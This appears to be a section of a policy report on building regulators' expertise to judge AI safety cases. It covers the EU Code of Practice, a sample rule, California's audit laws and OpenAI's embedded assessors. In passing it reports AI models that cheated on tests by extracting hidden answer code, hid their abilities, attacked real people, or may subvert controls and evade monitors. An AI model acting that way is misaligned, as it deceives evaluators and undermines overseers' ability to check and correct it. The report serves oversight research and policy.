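Regulators can promise to revise a rule without arranging to gather the evidence they would need to revise it. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) covers 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. Only five combined an advance commitment to reconsider a policy with an organised effort to produce new evidence for the decision. Those five dealt with air pollution, aviation safety, medicines already on sale, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

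Most of the others failed in simple ways. McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had carried out six promised review cycles of two, three or five years. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule. The search was informal and may have missed some successes. But the 32 initiatives were promising candidates, so the success rate among all American rules is probably much lower than five in 32.

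Air pollution is the most developed example. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years. The agency often missed the deadline and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but the reviews still changed many standards, tightening some and relaxing others. The standard for airborne particles first focused on visible smoke, then on particles smaller than 10 micrometres, and then on those smaller than 2.5, because studies had linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. As McCray and colleagues point out, researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that officials have permanently settled. A fixed review date for AI safety cases could create a similar demand for evaluation science.

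Agencies rarely introduced such reviews themselves. Officials worried about enforcing a rule that might soon change, about looking indecisive and about the cost. McCray and colleagues suspect that companies may also prefer a bad rule to an unstable one. In all five successful cases, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the policy. Regular reviews also depended on funding. Human nutrition standards were reviewed about every five years until the reviews lost their core funding in 1995, and only occasionally after that.

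### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has a provisional arrangement for AI. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, gives them one way to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Code's requirements for the most advanced models.

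A developer that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable. The justification must include a safety margin that allows for tests that understate the model's capabilities, later gains in those capabilities, and people evading its safeguards. The developer must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, explain how it decided to go ahead, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

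The report comes close to a safety case, although the developer does not have to lay out each step from the evidence to the conclusion. The developer does not need the AI Office to accept the report before releasing the model. It decides itself whether the risks are acceptable and normally sends the report by the time the model goes on sale.

A developer must update a model's report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a better testing method or a near miss involving a similar model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and reassess its general safety framework at least once a year.

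The Code itself may change more slowly. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in mid-2027. OpenAI's o3, which the statement names as one of the most advanced models of July 2025, was already several generations old by December 2026.

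The experts also expected part of the AI Act to become outdated. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The drafters had written the requirements for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. The drafters asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding measures of capability.

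Peer comparison, which Sabel and Zeitlin consider essential, is the Code's weakest element. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, so officials can't compare the results directly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, has compared eight developers' policies against the Code's measures, but the detailed reports go to the AI Office, and outsiders may never see them.

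The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official who finds a weak justification can therefore act on it, though usually only after the model is released.

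According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. This acts as a mild penalty default for companies that refuse to sign. But the drafters' proposal includes no harsher rule that would take effect if the Commission failed to update the Code.

### A sample safety case rule

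A government that wanted to require early safety cases could combine these ideas in five provisions, which would apply only to developers at the frontier:

1. For the first year, developers send the regulator a safety case before they release a new model or use it widely inside the company. The regulator can comment but cannot refuse.
2. After that, every such model needs acceptance, including those already in use. Acceptance lasts for six months or until the model's measured capability passes a limit stated in the safety case, whichever comes first.
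3. Every six months, the regulator publishes a list of the faults it finds most often, without company names or details that would help attackers.
4. Once a fault has been on the list for six months, the regulator refuses any safety case that contains it.
5. Each year, the regulator, developers, independent researchers and public-interest groups revise the required tests and the overall goal. If they have not agreed by the deadline, the regulator accepts no model more capable than those it has already accepted until they do.

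Temporary acceptance has precedents in medicine. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing", in which a regulator approves a drug earlier but only for certain patients, monitors the results more closely and then adjusts the licence. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even under ordinary drug law, the regulator can take an approved product off the market.

The list of faults would do for AI what the British offshore assessors' paper on explosion analysis did for oil platforms. It would also gradually raise the minimum standard by turning broad principles into detailed rules, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. Each new requirement would have some evidence behind it, because the list comes from mistakes developers have made.

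Regulators in other industries took three to five years to produce workable procedures, so one year of practice is short. The first acceptances would therefore be fairly unreliable, which is another reason to make them expire.

### When a model doubles its score

Suppose the regulator accepts a model on 1 March because it is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. It solves 20 of the 100 tasks in the main test, and according to the safety case, the risk stays acceptable up to a score of 30. By 1 May, the model scores 40.

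If the company raised the score by training the model further, it can't release the new version until the regulator accepts a new safety case, but customers can keep using the old version. The situation is harder if users raised the score by building better software around the released model, because that model is now more dangerous and the acceptance of its safety case lapses. The company then has to restrict the model, perhaps to vetted customers, while it writes a new case. It can't reuse the inability argument, so it has to show that its safeguards work. A developer that had already drafted a safeguards argument would lose less time, which gives all developers a reason to draft one early.

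With only the six-month expiry date, the acceptance would have lasted until 1 September, four months after the model reached 40. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", which could be shorter or longer.

The limit works only if someone keeps testing the model. If the score rose steadily, it passed 30 at the beginning of April, but a company that tested once a month might not find out until 1 May. Weekly tests would cut the delay to about a week. The regulator should also run the test itself from time to time, in case a company avoids testing.

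A doubling of the score would make a poor trigger, because a rise from 2 to 4 on two different sets of 100 tasks could easily be luck, and a model that already scores 60 out of 100 can't double its score. A limit tied to the safety argument avoids both problems.

The regulator can also learn from the episode. It might add "no allowance for better software around the model" to its next list of faults, so that within about a year it would refuse any safety case with that gap. It should warn the other developers immediately, as the American nuclear regulator does when a plant reports a dangerous event.

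However, if the score had doubled during the first year, the regulator could only have commented. Since some models can already cause serious harm, the government would need a separate emergency power to restrict them during that year.

### Objections to the sample rule

Norway's experience suggests that developers would hide their failures if they could. The sample rule makes safety cases compulsory, but a company can still leave out an embarrassing test. American airlines have partly solved this problem. Since 1997, according to Sabel and colleagues, a joint programme with the aviation regulator has let airline staff report their own departures from procedure with a promise of lenient treatment. A committee from the airline, the regulator and the union agrees on what to correct, and the regulator decides if the committee can't agree. An AI regulator could similarly be lenient about faults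 that developers report themselves and punish concealment heavily. Anonymity would offer less protection than in aviation, because with about ten developers, rivals could often guess whose fault was on the list.

Revision can also loosen a rule, as it did for some American air standards. This is sometimes right, since a test that seemed important may prove useless. If regulators could only add requirements, safety cases would fill up with unnecessary work. A better protection against unjustified loosening is to have independent experts publish their assessment of the evidence before anyone decides on a change.

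That would not protect the fallback, which is the weakest part of the sample rule. If the fallback would freeze the next model from a country's most successful company, the government may suspend the freeze at the last minute, and the company will expect this. The Commission's threat in Florence was more believable because competition law already existed and officials regularly used it. A milder fallback, such as cutting each acceptance from six months to three, would frighten developers less, but a government would be more likely to carry it out.

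AI may move faster than any cycle of revision. The capability limit helps with individual models because it does not depend on the yearly talks. But if a developer's newest model passes its limit every two months and a review takes three, the developer will never hold a valid acceptance for its latest version. The rule would then slow AI development to the pace of the reviews. A government that did not want this could hire more reviewers or let developers with supporting evidence argue for higher limits. If it did neither, reviewers would be under pressure to renew acceptances without reading the safety cases properly.

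## Building the same expertise without mandatory safety cases

Even a provisional rule takes time to pass and costs developers money. If officials could learn to judge safety arguments more cheaply, a government would have much less reason to require safety cases before anyone knows how to write good ones. The main alternatives are government testing under voluntary agreements, transparency laws, independent assessment, and oversight by government-authorised private bodies.

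### Testing models before release

OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company said it had worked with the British and American government institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research. For its o3 model, outside assessors received both early versions and the final release candidates.

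Britain's AISI has learned a lot about how tests go wrong that it could hardly have learned from documents. Its staff have dealt with a hacking exercise that nobody could solve, agents that attacked real people, and models that hid their abilities. It is harder to say what its American counterpart has gained, because that body has stopped publishing its research and keeps losing its leaders. Both seem to have recruited well at first. Ball (2025), who argues against a central government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, concedes in a footnote that, by most accounts, both institutes hired able experts.

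A private test shows the kind of judgement that testers practise. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measurement of its ability therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and handled the cheating. Someone who has had to decide how to handle cheating will know to ask, when reading a safety case, how the developer handled it.

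But testers mostly learn about the model. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Apollo adds that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

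Voluntary work can cover more than this. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and extensive private information about how they used and monitored AI. It assessed each company as a whole and planned the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically. An official who took part in something similar would practise weighing test results against evidence about a company's conduct. However, METR wrote the assessment itself, so it got less practice at finding the weak step in an argument that someone else wants accepted.

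The companies also kept some control over what the public learned. METR needed their approval to disclose private information, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. A government institute that relies on goodwill may face similar conditions, and it has no recourse if a developer stops cooperating.

### What transparency laws make developers publish

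California's SB 53 requires each of the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, according to the official digest reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

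Outsiders mainly learn from these laws to compare what a company does with what it promised. The Midas Project did this when it accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk tiers its framework described. It could not have made the complaint if the framework had been secret. State officials who investigate such complaints learn to read a company's wording closely, which also helps in reviewing safety cases.

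But following a framework does not show that a model is safe. Suppose a framework requires safeguards for any model that scores more than 30 on a hacking test, and the developer reports a score of 24. A reader can confirm that the developer followed the framework. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why 30 is a sensible limit and why 24 is not an underestimate. Reviewers most need practice on those two questions, and the published documents may not address either. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking developers to justify their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable.

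Officials could learn from incident reports when a judgement was wrong, which they often don't learn from reviewing safety cases. An official who receives a report of an escaped AI model can go back to the developer's earlier claims and find the one that failed. In the earlier invented model, slow learning greatly weakened the argument for starting early, and this feedback would speed learning up. A transparency law may therefore be more useful to a government that also reviews safety cases.

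### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who check AI companies. One of them, SB 813, covers "independent verification organisations", private auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff and whether the company it reviews has any control over it. An organisation may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the terms may not depend on the result.

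The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before carrying out any audit the law covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Auditors also may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

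Neither law guarantees that anyone will get any practice. Under SB 813, no developer has to hire a recognised organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California. Both laws also define audits narrowly, as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a reliable process for following its SB 53 framework without judging whether the framework makes its models safe. The recognised organisations may do broader work, but the law doesn't require it.

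Business groups objected that California was regulating AI auditors too early, much as others argue that safety case requirements should wait until the method is ready. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the Business Software Alliance's complaint that the state was setting up its own system while national and international standards were still developing. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors.

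In California, working groups will help develop the standards first. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and the agency has almost 16 months from the signing to finish the criteria. But unless companies volunteer for audits in the meantime, the groups will have few examples to learn from. The agency must review its criteria regularly, though the law sets no date for the reviews.

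The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, could provide the missing demand by requiring the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that the bill had support from both parties. OpenAI supports parts of it, the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

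OpenAI had already published a list of federal rules it wants. According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the list includes common protocols for independent assessment, prompt written notice when a model bypasses security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before release. Stanciuc points out that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Mandatory audits would give auditors plenty of practice, but officials would learn from the audits only if they read them and questioned the auditors.

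### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has gone further than these laws require by inviting assessors to work inside the company. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. It also plans to test the monitors.
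- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators can talk to the staff responsible and, depending on the task, see models at different stages of training, source code, training data, test results and monitoring records. OpenAI says the work complements its safety cases. Transluce will also get safety case documentation, so at least one outside organisation will read parts of OpenAI's arguments together with some of the evidence for them.

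Apollo's work comes closest to reviewing a safety case. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

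These claims depend on one another. Suppose monitors detect 60 per cent of attempts. If a model tried once, there is a 40 per cent chance that the records show nothing. If it tried three times, and detection was independent each time, that chance falls to about 6 per cent. Clean records are therefore fairly good evidence against frequent attempts but poor evidence against a single one. An assessor has to know how good the monitors are before deciding how much weight to give the third claim. Reviewers of full safety cases constantly have to make judgements of this kind.

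The conditions limit what everyone else can learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms, but Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is more serious because the Hugging Face incident showed how dangerous such models can be.

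Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seem to be able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Employees often point out what assessors have overlooked, so limited access to them is a real loss. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

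OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, but the arrangements vary. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and he thinks its role looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still be very useful to OpenAI, but helping to fix a training run is a different job from judging whether the run was safe.

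Companies have a legitimate reason to delay publishing some findings, since an account of a security hole could help attackers if the company had not yet closed it. OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. But delay and redaction both make it harder for a government to learn from the assessors' work. Transluce's complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An official would see the public version, which might omit the evidence needed to judge Transluce's reasoning.

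### Private bodies in place of a central regulator

Ball would give private organisations a permanent role. Under his proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose to join one, and that body would check that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect the developer from certain lawsuits when customers misuse its models. The bodies would compete, for example on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

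He gives several reasons for doubting that a central government regulator would do the job well:

- Regulators tend to defer to the companies they oversee, especially in technical fields where the companies know much more.
- Professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, would lobby a central regulator to hold the technology back.
- Governments are slow to adopt new technology, and a reviewer of AI will probably need to use the most advanced AI.
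- Legislatures often fail to fund agencies properly. The American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips lacked money and modern computers despite support from both parties.
- Developers may not trust a regulator with sensitive information that it could later use against them.

The funding problem is serious, as the small budget of AISI's American counterpart suggests. But most of these objections suggest that a government would give its reviewers poor tools or the wrong incentives, not that officials can't learn. Ball deliberately leaves recruitment off his list of problems unique to government because of the two institutes' success. His worry about deference even supports early practice, since officials who can judge an argument for themselves have less need to defer.

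Private bodies would also have incentive problems. A developer that can choose its overseer may prefer a lenient one. California's ban on payment that depends on the result would help, but an auditor that gives a bad verdict may still lose next year's contract. Ball acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards, but to enforce them the government would need people who can tell a strict review from a lax one. It is hard to see how officials would learn this without reviewing arguments themselves. Australia's offshore regulators had a similar problem when they paid consultants to assess safety cases, because the experience stayed with the consultants.

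The government could deal with part of this problem by testing each private body on a safety case with planted flaws and authorising only those that find enough of them. It could also have its own staff repeat a sample of the reviews each year. That would be cheaper than reviewing every case and would give a small group of officials regular practice.

California won't provide much of a test of Ball's idea, although the original version of its bill, SB 813, was close to it. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, private organisations would have certified AI systems, and certification could have protected developers in lawsuits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal. The version that became law says only that an audit under a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit, without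 settling it, so developers now gain much less by volunteering.

### What a public regulator would add

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment) that public regulation should apply to large AI companies rather than to particular models. Many proposals cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. OpenAI's o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a 2024 Californian bill, even though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A law could instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

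This approach would suit safety cases, because a company-wide duty could cover internal use, security and research as well as released products. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the requirements should be, and they don't argue for or against a central agency. But they consider helping policymakers and the public understand the risks one of the main tasks of regulation, and arguably the main one for now. If they are right, some of the people who gain expertise have to work for the public, rather than all of them being private assessors bound by confidentiality agreements.

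A public regulator can also have powers that no private assessor gets from a contract. It can demand evidence a company would rather not share. If the law allows, it can refuse approval, as the FDA's Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. It can review every developer, including those that would never invite assessors in, and compare their arguments.

Ball's doubts about capacity still apply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves mention the government's lack of technical expertise. In his own paper, however, Ball points out that only a few companies work at the frontier, so the state could follow what they do without a massive increase in its capacity. A modest team might be enough if the government paid it properly and protected it from political turnover. It would be sensible to keep skilled assessors outside government too, since the departures from AISI's American counterpart show how quickly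 a public body can lose people.

### Comparing the alternatives with a duty

| Route | Main cost | Speed | Access to evidence | Practice in judging a whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | Public money for staff and secure laboratories | Already under way | Good on the model, weaker on the company | Little |
| Transparency laws | Fairly low, mostly paperwork for developers | In force in California | Whatever the developer has to publish or report | Very little |
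| Independent assessment | Assessors' time, sometimes paid for by developers | Months for a pilot, until 2028 or 2029 for California's rules | Potentially excellent, but the developer sets the limits | Some, mainly for assessors |
| Private governance | Fees, donations and weaker rights to sue | Needs a new law | Depends on the terms of membership | Potentially a lot, but mainly for private staff |
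| Safety case duty | Developers' and reviewers' time, and possibly delays | Needs a new law, then perhaps three to five years to work well | The safety case and whatever else the law lets reviewers demand | A lot, including for officials |

Voluntary arrangements are faster. OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors about nine weeks after Altman's pledge, whereas California may take more than two years to open its register. Costs are harder to compare, because a thorough testing programme can cost more than reading documents. A small team that only reviewed safety cases could be much cheaper than AISI, but it would have to trust the developers' tests or pay someone to repeat them.

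The earlier invented model roughly illustrates how alternatives weaken the case for a duty. When half of the skill carried over and later flaws were no more harmful than early ones, starting early was worthwhile if fewer than 57 in 100 missed flaws caused extra harm. If the alternatives could provide three-quarters of the same skill, the duty would add only the remaining quarter, and the limit would fall to about 14 in 100. A government with a strong testing institute therefore has less to gain from a duty than one starting from nothing.

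That calculation treats skill as a single quantity, but testing models and reading safety cases teach different skills. Testing is probably the better way to learn to rerun experiments and draw out a model's abilities. It teaches people much less about judging whether a developer's claims support its conclusion, or how confident a minister should be in that conclusion. Someone excellent at testing could still approve a safety case with a step missing from its argument.

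### Preparation for a duty

Cheaper routes teach several of the skills a reviewer needs at least as well as mandatory safety cases do, so the premise that no cheaper route teaches as much is only partly right. But none of the four reliably gives public officials practice in judging a developer's complete argument, so they are better preparation for a safety case requirement than a replacement for it.

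A government could get some of that practice without a new law. It could send officials to work with embedded assessors, if the developer agreed, and ask for the unredacted reports. It could also ask developers that already write safety cases to let officials review a few in confidence, with no power to delay a release. OpenAI has agreed to show safety case documentation to Transluce, so it might agree to show it to a government. These arrangements would cost little and could begin within months. The reviews would resemble an information-only duty, except that developers could choose which cases to share and stop sharing them whenever officials' objections became inconvenient.

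Legislators could use Transluce's review of OpenAI to judge how much that exception matters. Transluce has promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declines little of importance, voluntary review may be enough for now, at least for that company. If it withholds evidence that Transluce needed, legislators will be able to see from the refusals what a law would have to require developers to share.
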